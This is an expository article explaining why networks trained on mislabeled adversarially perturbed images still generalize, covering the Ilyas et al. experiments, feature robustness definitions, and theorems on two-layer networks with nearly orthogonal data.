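# Why Training on Mislabeled Adversarial Perturbations Generalizes: Theoretical Accounts

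## What did the relabeling experiments find, and what must a theory explain?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed from a trained network, that pushes the network's output towards a chosen class. Perturbation learning is the training of a neural network only on perturbed inputs, each labeled with the class its perturbation targets. On photographs, the perturbation is usually too faint for a person to notice, so the training images look like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks trained on such sets nevertheless classified clean, correctly labeled test images far above chance.

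The finding became the main experimental support for the claim that neural networks are so easy to fool because adversarial perturbations alter patterns that really do predict the class. For several years, no one had proved the effect, even in a simplified model. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki gave the first proof in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), for a small network and a special kind of data. Later that year, they published a second set of theorems for very wide networks.

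### Classifiers, gradients and perturbations

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each color, and returns a score for every class. It predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function combines the scores and a label into one number, which is large when the classifier gives that label a low score. Training adjusts the classifier's weights in small steps that lower the average loss over a set of labeled examples. The gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, gives the direction of each step.

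The input gradient measures how the loss for a given label changes as each pixel changes, with the network's weights held fixed. Moving a picture a short way against this gradient raises the network's confidence in that label. A targeted adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture, within a size limit ε (epsilon), that raises confidence in a class t chosen by the attacker. Formally, the attacker looks for the picture x′ that minimizes the loss L(x′, t) among all pictures with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original.

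The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at x, takes a small step against the input gradient of the loss for t, moves the result back to the nearest allowed point if it is more than ε from x, and repeats.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 color photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues set ε to 0.5 in Euclidean distance and ran 100 steps of PGD. Spread evenly over 3,072 numbers, a change of length 0.5 moves each of them by about 0.009, a little more than two of the 256 brightness levels in a normal image file. A picture whose numbers are around one half has a length of about 28, more than fifty times that of the perturbation.

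### One frog, relabeled

Ilyas and colleagues trained a first network, a ResNet-50 (a standard fifty-layer image network), on clean, correctly labeled data. They then worked through the training images one at a time.

For example, the procedure might start with a photograph labeled "frog" and pick "horse" as the target label, a pairing Kumano and colleagues use. PGD uses the first network's input gradients to compute a perturbation that makes that network classify the frog as a horse, though a person still sees a frog. The procedure then adds the perturbed photograph to a new training set, labeled "horse" instead of "frog".

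After every training image has gone through these steps, a second network is trained in the ordinary way on the new set, starting from random weights. It has no access to the first network's weights or scores, and its training set contains no unperturbed images. It is then tested on the original, clean test images with their true labels. A photograph of a horse counts as correct only if the network classifies it as "horse", even though the training images with that label showed frogs, trucks, cats and so on, each with a faint pattern added.

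The new training set has two versions, which differ in how the target label is chosen. In the random-target version, the label is drawn uniformly from all ten classes, including the true one, so about one picture in ten keeps its correct label by chance. Including the true class makes a frog exactly as likely to be labeled "frog" as anything else, so a picture's visible content does not predict its label. Kumano and colleagues exclude the true class, which makes the visible content slight evidence against the correct label.

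In the shifted-target set, each image's target label is the next class in order, so frogs become "horse", horses become "ship", and trucks wrap around to "airplane". The visible content predicts the training label perfectly, so a second network that relied on it would call a test frog a horse and score close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues built this second version partly because an attack on randomly labeled images can create a small correlation between robust, visible features and the target labels (robust feature leakage), as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained to critics later that year in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019).

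### How well the second network does

On CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy, the second network reached 63.3% after training on the random-target set and 43.7% after training on the shifted-target set, compared with 95.3% after normal training. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs that they sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects, and the accuracies were higher than on CIFAR-10. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026).

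| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-target set | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

The random-target figure replicated almost exactly. The shifted-target figure was ten points lower in the replication but still more than three times chance, which suggests that the strength of that effect depends considerably on the details of the attack and training. A theory should probably aim to explain why this figure is well above 10% rather than its exact value.

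The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to compare with chance than the CIFAR-10 results. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories that the set pools, so if every category supplies equally many test pictures, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. The second network has no obvious way to learn that shortcut, because relabeling breaks the link between how often a label occurs in training and how often the class occurs in the test.

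Ilyas and colleagues chose learning rates and similar settings by grid search, so the second networks might have benefited from tuning against the test set. To check, the researchers tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images that others had collected in the style of the original. The networks scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (shifted targets). The researchers also reported accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak, because they could not have identified the peak using a validation set drawn from the relabeled data.

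The shifted-target network was also tested against shifted labels, so that "ship" is the right answer for a horse. It scored 16.2% on the shifted labels and 43.7% on the true ones. The rule linking each visible object in the training set to its shifted label therefore influenced the network, but less than the perturbations did.

The other is a control, in which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both training sets using a first network that had gone through adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to small perturbations. PGD with the same budget mostly fails to change such a network's predictions, so the perturbations should carry much less information about the target class. The photographs and the labeling rule were unchanged. The second network trained on shifted targets scored 5.8% on true labels and 65.5% on shifted ones, so it learned to label frogs as horses, as expected. With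 random targets, the second network scored 25.2% on true labels, well below the 63.3% of the main experiment but still above chance, and leakage is a plausible reason for the remainder. The control makes it hard to attribute the main result to training on wrong labels alone, because the result depends on perturbations from an ordinary first network.

### Useful features, robust and otherwise

Ilyas and colleagues define several terms to describe what the perturbations contain. They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and pictures x drawn together with their labels from a data distribution. A feature is any function f from pictures to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature could be how furry an animal looks or a weighted sum of pixels that has no meaning to people. E denotes the average over the distribution, and Δ(x) denotes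 the set of perturbations allowed at x.

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ. It correlates with the true label.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where the infimum runs over all δ in Δ(x). The correlation survives even when an adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation for each picture separately.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ bounded away from zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

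The definitions are easiest to see with a linear feature, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ plus a constant, and perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε. The worst perturbation points opposite to y·w and lowers y · f(x) by exactly ε‖w‖ for every picture, so a feature with usefulness ρ keeps ρ − ε‖w‖ under attack. If the pictures vary little along the direction of w, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for example, scaling f to unit variance requires ‖w‖ = 20, and a perturbation of length 0.5 can shift the feature by ten standard deviations. Since usefulness cannot exceed 1, this feature is non-robust however well it predicts the label on clean data. Faint, consistent patterns are therefore non-robust features, while broad differences between pictures tend to be robust ones.

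In this framework, a classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Ordinary training lowers the loss by putting weight on any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

In the random-target set, Ilyas and colleagues wanted features that are non-robustly useful on the original data to correlate with the new labels, and all other features to have a correlation of about zero. In the shifted-target set, they wanted the non-robust features to correlate positively with the new labels and the robust ones negatively. Nobody can list the features of CIFAR-10 and check each one's correlation, so they used a trained network as a stand-in, and they say that the construction only approximates these conditions.

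The definitions are also broader than the intuition behind them. Ilyas and colleagues concede that one could take a useful robust feature, mix in a fragile component with no predictive value, and obtain something that counts as useful and non-robust. They answer that the experiment rules this case out, because the second network would not have generalized if the perturbations had changed only that component. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every distribution has non-robust features under it.

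### World 1 and World 2

Under the non-robust-feature hypothesis, standard adversarial perturbations work by changing predictive but fragile features that belong to the data. The paper attributes adversarial vulnerability to "models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". A network trained for accuracy uses any signal that helps, including signals that people can't see and an attacker can easily flip. The hypothesis also explains transfer, in which a perturbation computed for one network works against another trained independently. Two networks that learn from the same kind of data will pick up similar fragile features, so the same perturbation works on both.

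The paper contrasts two possible explanations, which it calls World 1 and World 2. In World 1, an adversarial perturbation exploits a direction that is irrelevant to the task. The network has a bug, perhaps from overfitting to a finite sample, and the perturbation triggers it. In World 2, the perturbation moves the input along a direction that is useful for classifying clean images, so the pattern that makes the network classify a frog as a horse also helps it recognize real horses.

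Perturbation learning is meant to tell these apart, and Engstrom and colleagues explain how with a simplified example of World 1. Suppose the first network puts a large weight on some coordinate f(x) that does not generalize to natural images. An attacker can then make the network predict either class by making f(x) slightly positive or slightly negative. A second network trained on the resulting images would also learn to rely on f(x). Since f(x) carries no information about natural images, the second network would do no better than guessing on the clean test set. The actual second networks did much better than guessing, so World 1 cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

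Engstrom and colleagues have described the argument as an existence claim. A footnote in the original paper acknowledges that vulnerability may have other sources. In their later replies, they listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had not meant to make. By then, Nakkiran had constructed perturbations that fool the first network but teach a second network almost nothing. Engstrom and colleagues also rejected the reading that the dataset alone is responsible, since only certain architectures may be able to learn the features in question. They do maintain that fixing the bugs in our models will not eliminate adversarial examples.

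The experiment shows that perturbations carry information that helps classify clean images. The hypothesis also claims that this information consists of non-robust features, in the sense defined above, but the experiment does not test this. Kumano and colleagues ask how a perturbation can contain class features and why a network can generalize from them, but they explicitly do not consider whether those features are robust or non-robust.

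### Two procedures that look similar

Perturbation learning is easily confused with adversarial training, which has a similar name and also trains a network on perturbed images. In adversarial training, a perturbed frog keeps the label "frog", and the perturbations come from the network being trained, with new ones computed at every step. The purpose is to make that network accurate under attack. In perturbation learning, the perturbed frog is labeled "horse", and the perturbations are computed only once, from a separate first network. The second network is not expected to be robust, since the purpose of training it is to find out what the perturbations contain.

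Learning with noisy labels is more closely related to perturbation learning. It often succeeds when some fraction of the labels, perhaps 20%, is wrong, because most images of each class are still labeled correctly and the errors average out. In perturbation learning, however, the correct label is no more common than any wrong one in the random-target set, and it never appears in the shifted-target set. The second network therefore can't have learned about the true classes by averaging out label errors.

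### What needs explaining

A theory of perturbation learning must first explain what the perturbation contains. PGD computes the perturbation from the frog image, the target label "horse" and the first network's gradients, without using any horse images. Any information about horses in the result must therefore have come through the first network's weights, which were learned from the clean training images. A satisfying theory would trace that path and express the perturbation in terms of those images.

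A theory must also explain why the second network can learn from the perturbations, even though it starts from different random weights and may have a different architecture. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a shifted-target set made with a ResNet-50. All five learned from it to varying degrees, and those that did better on clean images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. What the network learns must also carry over to unperturbed images, since a real horse in the test set has no PGD pattern added to it. If a network trained to respond to that pattern also responds to real horses, the two must have something in common, and a theory has to identify it.

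Last, a theory must explain why networks learn from the perturbation even though the visible, wrongly labeled content of the images is more than fifty times as large. With random targets, the frogs and trucks labeled "horse" might cancel one another out, but a large network can also memorize each of them, and a proof would have to show that this memorization does little harm on new images. With shifted targets, no cancellation is possible, because every frog in the training set is labeled "horse". A network could learn this rule without meeting any exceptions, yet the second network of Ilyas and colleagues still gave the true label more than twice as often as the label the rule prescribes.

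## How can a small perturbation carry what a classifier has learned?

In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, we can trace exactly how information about the training images passes through the weights into a perturbation. The proofs for neural networks all build on this idea.

### Training adds up the training set

A linear classifier for two classes, labeled +1 and −1, has one weight for each number in the input. It scores an input x by taking the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ with the weight vector w, and predicts the sign of the score.

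The loss on a training example (x_n, y_n) falls as y_n⟨w, x_n⟩ rises, and the quickest way to raise this product is to move w in the direction of y_n x_n. Each step of gradient training therefore adds a positive multiple of y_n x_n to the weights for every example. If w starts at zero, then however long training lasts,

w = Σ c_n y_n x_n, with every c_n ≥ 0.

The coefficients c_n depend on the loss. The logistic loss, a common choice, gives more weight to examples that the classifier gets wrong or barely right. The simplest loss, −y_n⟨w, x_n⟩, weights all examples equally, so w is always a multiple of the average of y_n x_n. If horses have the label +1 and frogs −1, this w is proportional to the sum of the horse pictures minus the sum of the frog pictures.

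An attacker holds w fixed and changes x instead. The score ⟨w, x⟩ rises fastest in the direction of w, whatever x is, so the input gradient is the weight vector itself, up to sign and scale. The best perturbation of length ε towards a target label t is

ε · t · w/|w|.

Many small steps give the same result as one large step because the direction never changes. The perturbation that pushes a frog image towards "horse" is therefore a faint copy of all the training images of horses minus all the training images of frogs.

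### A worked example with random targets

The following made-up example illustrates how a second classifier can learn from such a faint perturbation when the rest of each image has the wrong label. It is not a published result, but it is simple enough to work out in full.

Each input is x = yμ + z. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, μ is a fixed vector that distinguishes the two classes, and z is independent standard Gaussian noise in each of d coordinates. With d = 10,000 and |μ| = 3, the noise in one input has a length of about 100, so μ is hard to see in any single input. But a classifier that knew μ exactly would be right 99.9% of the time.

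The first classifier, w, is the average of y_n x_n over N = 1,000 training examples. Since y_n · y_n = 1, every term contains one copy of μ, and the average is μ plus averaged noise. Averaging shrinks the noise from a length of √d to √(d/N), which is 3.16 here, so w has a length of about √(9 + 10) = 4.36. On a new input, y⟨w, x⟩ has a mean of about 9 and a standard deviation of 4.36. The mean is 2.06 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is about 98% accurate.

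Now flip a coin for each training input to choose a target t_n, and add the perturbation ε t_n w/|w| with ε = 1. This changes the input by about one hundredth of its length. The second classifier is the average of t_n times the perturbed input. Since t_n · t_n = 1, it equals

v = (average of t_n x_n) + ε w/|w|.

The first term is interference from the original inputs and their arbitrary new labels. The second term is the signal, which is the first classifier's weight vector scaled to length ε. The perturbation changes sign with the target in the training data, so multiplying it by the target makes all the copies point the same way. The copies add up without canceling, while the original inputs mostly cancel one another out.

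With 1,000 examples, the interference has a length of about 3.16, still three times that of the signal. But its direction is almost random, so it acts mainly as noise on new inputs. The signal has an inner product of about 2.06 with μ, so on a new input, the second classifier's score in favor of the true label has a mean of about 2.06 and a standard deviation of √(10 + 1) ≈ 3.32. This gives an accuracy of about 73%, which varies by roughly three percentage points between draws because of chance correlations between the coin flips and the true labels.

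| Training examples N | Length of interference | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 81% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 98% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

More data helps in two ways. It makes the first classifier's weights a less noisy estimate of μ, and it shrinks the interference in proportion to √(d/N), while the signal's length stays at ε. If the first classifier's mean score is r standard deviations above zero, the second classifier's is about r · ε/√(ε² + d/N). The perturbation's size relative to a single image therefore matters much less than its size relative to what remains of the images after averaging.

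The perturbations in this example rarely fool the first classifier. Each training input is part of w, which raises the average score of the training inputs to about 19 in favor of their true labels, and a perturbation of length 1 shifts a score by only 4.36. The second classifier still learns from these failed attacks, so an attack doesn't need to succeed for its perturbation to carry class information. At ε = 5, only a twentieth of the input's length, the attack changes the first classifier's prediction on about three quarters of the training inputs whose target differs from their label, and with N = 1,000 the second classifier reaches 96% accuracy.

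The cancellation depends on the targets being random. If every target were the opposite of the true label, the original inputs would add up to a pattern that would push the classifier toward the wrong labels. For networks with one hidden layer, Kumano and colleagues derive a decision boundary with one term for the interference and one for the signal.

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) reports an experiment on very similar data. The two classes are Gaussian clouds shifted by 0.3 in each of 100 coordinates, so |μ| is again 3, and the networks have 100 hidden units. The second network trains on the perturbations alone, without the original inputs. In the linear example, this would remove the interference and make the second classifier an exact multiple of the first, however small ε is. With ε = 0.01, the second network's predictions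 matched the first's more closely as the number of dimensions grew. That trend is a little hard to interpret, because adding coordinates with a shift of 0.3 also moves the classes further apart, from |μ| = 0.95 at 10 dimensions to 3 at 100.

### What random starting weights add

The linear classifier could start from zero, but neural networks normally start from random weights so that their hidden units learn different things. Traces of those starting weights remain in the input gradient after training.

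In a network with one hidden layer of m units, often called a two-layer or depth-2 network, unit i computes ⟨v_i, x⟩ and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The network's score is the sum of the units' outputs, each multiplied by an output weight α_i. A small change to x affects the score only through the active units, those with positive values, so the input gradient is the sum of α_i v_i over those units.

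By the same argument as in the linear case, training adds a weighted sum of training inputs to each v_i's random starting value. The gradient therefore splits into an initialization part, which comes from the random starting weights, and a training part, which comes from the data. Unlike in the linear case, the weighting of the training set depends on the input at which the gradient is taken, because different inputs activate different sets of units.

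For wide networks, Kumano and colleagues prove that the perturbation points in the direction of a weighted sum of the training inputs plus a remainder from the network's initialization. With the simplest loss, the length of the sum can grow in proportion to the training time and to √d, where d is the input dimension, while the remainder stays bounded up to logarithmic factors. Longer training and higher-dimensional inputs can therefore make the remainder small relative to the sum.

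The initialization part contains no information about the data, but it can be enough to fool a network. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri et al., 2021) shows this for untrained networks. For an input of length √d, the score and gradient of such a network are both typically around 1 in size, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. A single step of roughly constant length along the gradient therefore flips the sign of the score. Because the network is untrained, this perturbation is a sum of random weight vectors.

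Training does not necessarily change this. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) studied networks of width m whose weights stay close to their starting values, with each unit's weight vector moving by at most a constant divided by √m. They proved that one gradient step still flips the prediction with high probability, whatever algorithm trained the network, provided that the network is wide but not exponentially wide. For inputs of length 1 in d dimensions, the step needs a length of order 1/√d. Under their scaling, the random starting weights give the gradient a length of order √d, and training can change the gradient by no more than a constant. Almost all of the perturbation therefore comes from the starting weights, and that part contains no information about the classes for a second network to learn.

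Some of the initialization part can also survive very long training, because every update is a combination of training inputs and so cannot change the weights in a direction that no training input contains. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied data confined to a linear subspace with ℓ fewer dimensions than the d-dimensional input space. The weights keep their random starting values in the ℓ directions orthogonal to the subspace. At an input that activates k of the m units, the gradient's component in those directions has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with high probability. If half the units are active and ℓ is nine tenths of d, the bound is about 0.47. They also prove that, under further conditions, small perturbations in these directions change the prediction.

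Real images don't lie exactly in such a subspace, but Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of its variance, so training gets little information about much of the input space. Starting from smaller weights, or adding a penalty on large weights, made the networks in their setting more robust in the unused directions. Either change should also mean that a larger share of the perturbation lies in the directions the data does use.

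### Adversarial directions made of training points

With a suitable loss, very long training can remove the initialization part altogether. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights can always reduce the logistic loss further, so the weights grow without limit and their starting values become negligible. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had described the directions to which the weights can converge, using the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favor of its label. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of this problem, which is a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a solution. This point may not be even a local optimum, but one of the conditions requires each unit's weight vector to be exactly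 a weighted sum of training inputs.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, used this fact to find an explicit adversarial direction. They assume that

- the network has two layers with ReLU units, and gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss has reached a KKT point;
- all m training inputs have length √d, and each class makes up at least some fraction c of them;
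- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, with m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different inputs.

The theorem is about the vector z = η Σ y_i x_i, where η > 0 sets its length. Subtracting z from any positive training input, or adding it to any negative one, flips the sign of the network's score. The length of z is at most of order √(d/(c²m)), where m is the number of training examples (not hidden units), so the bound shrinks as m grows within the range the theorem allows. If the classes are balanced and there are on the order of d nearly orthogonal examples, a perturbation of constant length flips the sign of the score for every training input, even though each input has length √d.

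The proof first shows that every training example has a score of exactly 1 in favor of its label. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, moving against Σ y_i x_i changes the inner product with each training input in a predictable direction. For a positive example, the move never increases the contribution of units with positive output weights, and it lowers the combined contribution of those with negative weights by at least 2. The score therefore falls from 1 to −1 or below.

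Vardi and colleagues show how small changes add up using an example with d training inputs, one along each coordinate axis and half in each class. A network with one unit per input can have bias terms (constants added before the ReLU) that keep each unit's output at zero unless the input is close to that unit's training example. Changing this network's answer takes a perturbation of length at least √d/2. The biases can instead be zero, which fits the data with smaller weights but puts every training input at the activation threshold of all the other units. A perturbation of length 2√2 can then slightly activate every unit of the opposite class, and their combined output exceeds that of the correct unit. At d = 10,000, the two lengths are 50 and about 2.8. The vulnerability comes from the kind of solution that gradient training favors rather than from the data, since robust networks also exist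 in the theorem's general setting.

The same z works for all the training inputs and for every network that satisfies the assumptions, whatever its width or starting weights. This would explain transfer between such networks, because z depends only on the training set they share. At CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the limit on the number of examples would be 1,024 even if the inputs were perfectly orthogonal, far below the 50,000 in the actual training set. This limit may partly reflect the method of proof. In experiments with up to d^1.5 random points, the same kind of direction flipped every point whose score was at or close to the minimum, and at least 92% of the points had such scores.

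But those experiments used labels chosen at random, independently of the inputs, so there was no pattern to learn. The vector Σ y_i x_i still summarizes the training set and fools the network, but it doesn't help classify new inputs. Likewise, w in the linear example contains only averaged noise if μ is zero. A theory of perturbation learning therefore has to show that the sum reflects the real classes, not just the training data.

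A later theorem, from *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023), supplies this for clustered data. It assumes k Gaussian clusters, and each cluster has a single label. The cluster means have length √d and small inner products with one another, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of at most 1 per coordinate. The theorem again covers two-layer ReLU networks at a KKT point, but the inputs no longer have to be nearly orthogonal as long as the cluster means are. The training set needs at least k·ln²(d) examples, enough to cover every cluster, and can be much larger than d.

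With high probability, such a network classifies new inputs accurately, but a perturbation along Σ y^(j) μ^(j), the sum of the cluster means, each multiplied by its label, flips its classification of almost all of them. The perturbation's length is at most of order √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smallest fraction of clusters with either label. A different network with the same architecture would need a perturbation longer than √d/8. If the noise shrinks to zero, each cluster becomes a single point, and the 2022 theorem follows from the 2023 one.

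A preliminary lemma about the same direction may be the 2023 paper's most useful result for perturbation learning. Frei and colleagues show that the sign of ⟨Σ y^(j) μ^(j), x⟩ gives the correct label for a new input with probability approaching 1 as d grows. The direction that fools the trained network is therefore also an accurate linear classifier. A second classifier that extracted this direction from the perturbations would generalize, although neither paper trains one.

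The assumptions are still unrealistic for image data. The condition on the clusters includes a term that grows with σ√d·ln(d), and with σ = 1, even two clusters with orthogonal means need about 1.4 million dimensions to satisfy it. With much tighter clusters (σ = 0.01), the condition allows 26 clusters with orthogonal means at d = 10,000.

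## How does the proof for nearly orthogonal training data work?

The theorems about adversarial directions in the previous section concern one trained network. In the first of their two papers, Kumano and colleagues add a second network, trained on the perturbed inputs. Their proof applies a single theorem about nearly orthogonal data twice, first to the clean training set to show what the perturbations contain, and then to the perturbed set to show what the second network learns from the perturbations.

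### The setting

Both networks have one hidden layer of m units and compute

f(x) = Σ a_j φ(⟨w_j, x⟩).

The activation φ is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative values by a constant γ between 0 and 1. Half of the output weights a_j equal 1/√m and half equal −1/√m. Training changes only the hidden weights w_j, and there are no bias terms. The loss is logistic or exponential, and gradient flow runs for infinite time.

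There are two classes, labeled +1 and −1. Kumano and colleagues draw each target at random from these two labels rather than always flipping the true label, so about half of the inputs keep their correct label by chance.

### The first network's boundary

The theorem that the proof uses twice comes from *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022). Let R_min and R_max be the lengths of the shortest and longest of the N training inputs, and let p be the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different inputs. The theorem assumes that

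p ≤ γ³ R_min⁴ / (3N R_max²).

Gradient flow then drives the loss to zero from any starting weights. In the limit, the network's prediction for any input z is the sign of ⟨q, z⟩, where

q = Σ λ_n y_n x_n,

and every λ_n lies between 1/(2R_max²) and 3/(2γ²R_min²).

The boundary between the network's two predictions is a hyperplane through the origin, even though the network's score is not a linear function of the input. The vector q has the same form as the weights of the linear classifier in the previous section. If all the inputs have the same length, the largest coefficient in q is at most 3/γ² times the smallest, so every example contributes to q and none dominates.

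The proof starts from the weighted sum that the KKT conditions give for each unit:

w_j = a_j Σ λ_n y_n s_nj x_n.

Here s_nj is the slope of unit j's activation at x_n, which is 1 if ⟨w_j, x_n⟩ is positive and γ if it is negative. The conditions also allow λ_n to be positive only if example n has a score of exactly 1 in favor of its label.

The first step is to show that no coefficient is too large. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, an example's score comes mostly from its own term in the sum, and the leaky ReLU keeps at least a fraction γ of that term. A coefficient above the upper bound would make the score exceed 1, which contradicts the KKT conditions. A coefficient also can't be too small, because the other examples contribute too little to bring the score up to 1 on their own.

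These bounds fix the sign of every unit's response to every training input. A unit with a positive output weight has a positive inner product with each positive example and a negative one with each negative example. All such units therefore have the same slopes and end up with the same weight vector, v. The units with negative output weights share another vector, u. Up to a common factor,

v = Σ₊ λ_n x_n − γ Σ₋ λ_n x_n and u = Σ₋ λ_n x_n − γ Σ₊ λ_n x_n,

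where Σ₊ and Σ₋ run over the positive and negative examples. However wide the network is, it behaves as if it had two units. Its score is a positive multiple of φ(⟨v, x⟩) − φ(⟨u, x⟩). Since φ is strictly increasing, this is positive exactly when ⟨v − u, x⟩ is positive, and v − u equals (1 + γ)q.

The last step fails for an ordinary ReLU, because both units can output zero at the same input. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the boundary may then not be linear. The assumption of infinitely small training steps seems to matter less. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023), Kou, Chen and Gu studied gradient descent with ordinary steps on nearly orthogonal data. For leaky ReLU networks, they showed that the stable rank of the weights, which is roughly the number of independent directions that the units use, converges to 1. For ReLU networks,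 they could prove only that it stays below a constant.

A linear boundary can also be wrong for the data. Frei and colleagues give an example in which inputs cluster around four points, μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are orthogonal and equally long. Inputs near ±μ₁ have one label, and inputs near ±μ₂ have the other. In high enough dimensions, this data meets the theorem's condition, so the network fits every training example. On new inputs it is right only half the time, as any linear classifier would be. The proof for perturbation learning concerns agreement between the two networks and does not show that either is accurate.

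### How many examples can be nearly orthogonal?

The condition on p is loosest when all inputs have the same length R and γ is close to 1. Even then, it only allows inner products of up to R²/(3N). In the N × N matrix of inner products between training inputs, the off-diagonal entries in any row therefore add up to less than a third of the diagonal entry. A matrix with this property (strict diagonal dominance) is invertible, so the inputs are linearly independent.

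At most d vectors in d dimensions can be linearly independent. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, so it cannot satisfy the condition. Linear preprocessing, such as centering or rescaling the images, doesn't help. Even two of the ten classes contain 10,000 images, which is still too many.

Linear independence is also much weaker than the theorem's condition. For N Gaussian inputs, Frei and colleagues show that a dimension of order N² is enough to satisfy the condition, up to logarithmic factors. In 10,000 dimensions, two random inputs typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in absolute value, and the condition allows at most 1/(3N), so it holds for only about a dozen inputs. In the linear example with 1,000 inputs, the inner products were around 100, but the condition would allow only about 3.

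Frei and colleagues call near-orthogonality a common property of high-dimensional data, but they describe CIFAR-10 as not high-dimensional. They trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden units on it to test whether the weights would still concentrate in a few directions, as measured by their stable rank. In the limit described by the theorem, the stable rank is at most 2. With TensorFlow's default starting weights, it never fell below 74 in a million steps. With starting weights 50 times smaller, it fell to 3.25. Ordinary training on real images can therefore end up far from the theorem's limit.

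### From the perturbation to the second network

To attack the first network, Kumano and colleagues move each input straight towards or away from the boundary. With t_n as the target for input n, the perturbation is

η_n = ε t_n q/‖q‖.

Every perturbation is again the same vector up to sign, and the training inputs that make up this vector don't cancel one another out because they are nearly orthogonal. If each input has length of order √d, then q has length of order √(N/d), and the inner product of q with each training input has the same sign as that input's label.

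In their later paper, Kumano and colleagues call this attack "oracle-based", because an attacker would need to know the boundary, which is possible to compute only in limited settings. Real attacks use the gradient of the network's own score or loss. The appendix to the first paper covers these attacks too. At a positive training input, the gradient of the score is proportional to v − γu, which equals

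(1 + γ²) Σ₊ λ_n x_n − 2γ Σ₋ λ_n x_n.

This is again a weighted sum of training inputs, with somewhat more weight on the input's own class. Using the gradient of the loss changes only its length and sign, which the attack sets. The limit on ε and the growth rates for a typical test input are the same, so the choice of attack is probably one of the less important simplifications.

The second network trains on the inputs x_n + η_n with labels t_n. If these are also nearly orthogonal, the boundary theorem applies again, with new coefficients λ′_n. The second network's prediction for z is the sign of Σ λ′_n t_n ⟨x_n + η_n, z⟩. As in the linear example, multiplying by the targets makes all the perturbations point the same way. Dividing by the sum of the coefficients gives Theorem 4.1 of the paper, in which the second network's prediction is the sign of

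A(z) + B(z), with A(z) = Σ λ′_n t_n ⟨x_n, z⟩ / Σ λ′_n and B(z) = ε⟨q, z⟩/‖q‖.

The image term A is what the second network learns from the original inputs and their new labels. The perturbation term B is ε times the signed distance from z to the first network's boundary, so it has the same sign as the first network's prediction. The two networks agree wherever B is larger than A in absolute value. The formula does not include either network's width or starting weights.

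### When does the perturbation term win?

Suppose a test input z has inner products of about the same size c with all N training inputs. With random targets, the N terms in A have random signs, so their average is about c/√N in size. In B, the sum ⟨q, z⟩ is about Nc/d in size if its terms do not cancel. Dividing this sum by the length of q and multiplying by ε, which the proof allows to be of order √(d/N), makes B about c. The perturbation term B is therefore about √N times as large as A.

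Kumano and colleagues work this out for c = d/√N, the largest value possible when z has length √d and all N inner products are of similar size. The image term is then of order d/N and the perturbation term of order d/√N. This test input is unusual because it lies about √N times as far from the first network's boundary as the training inputs do, but the ratio between the terms is the same for smaller values of c.

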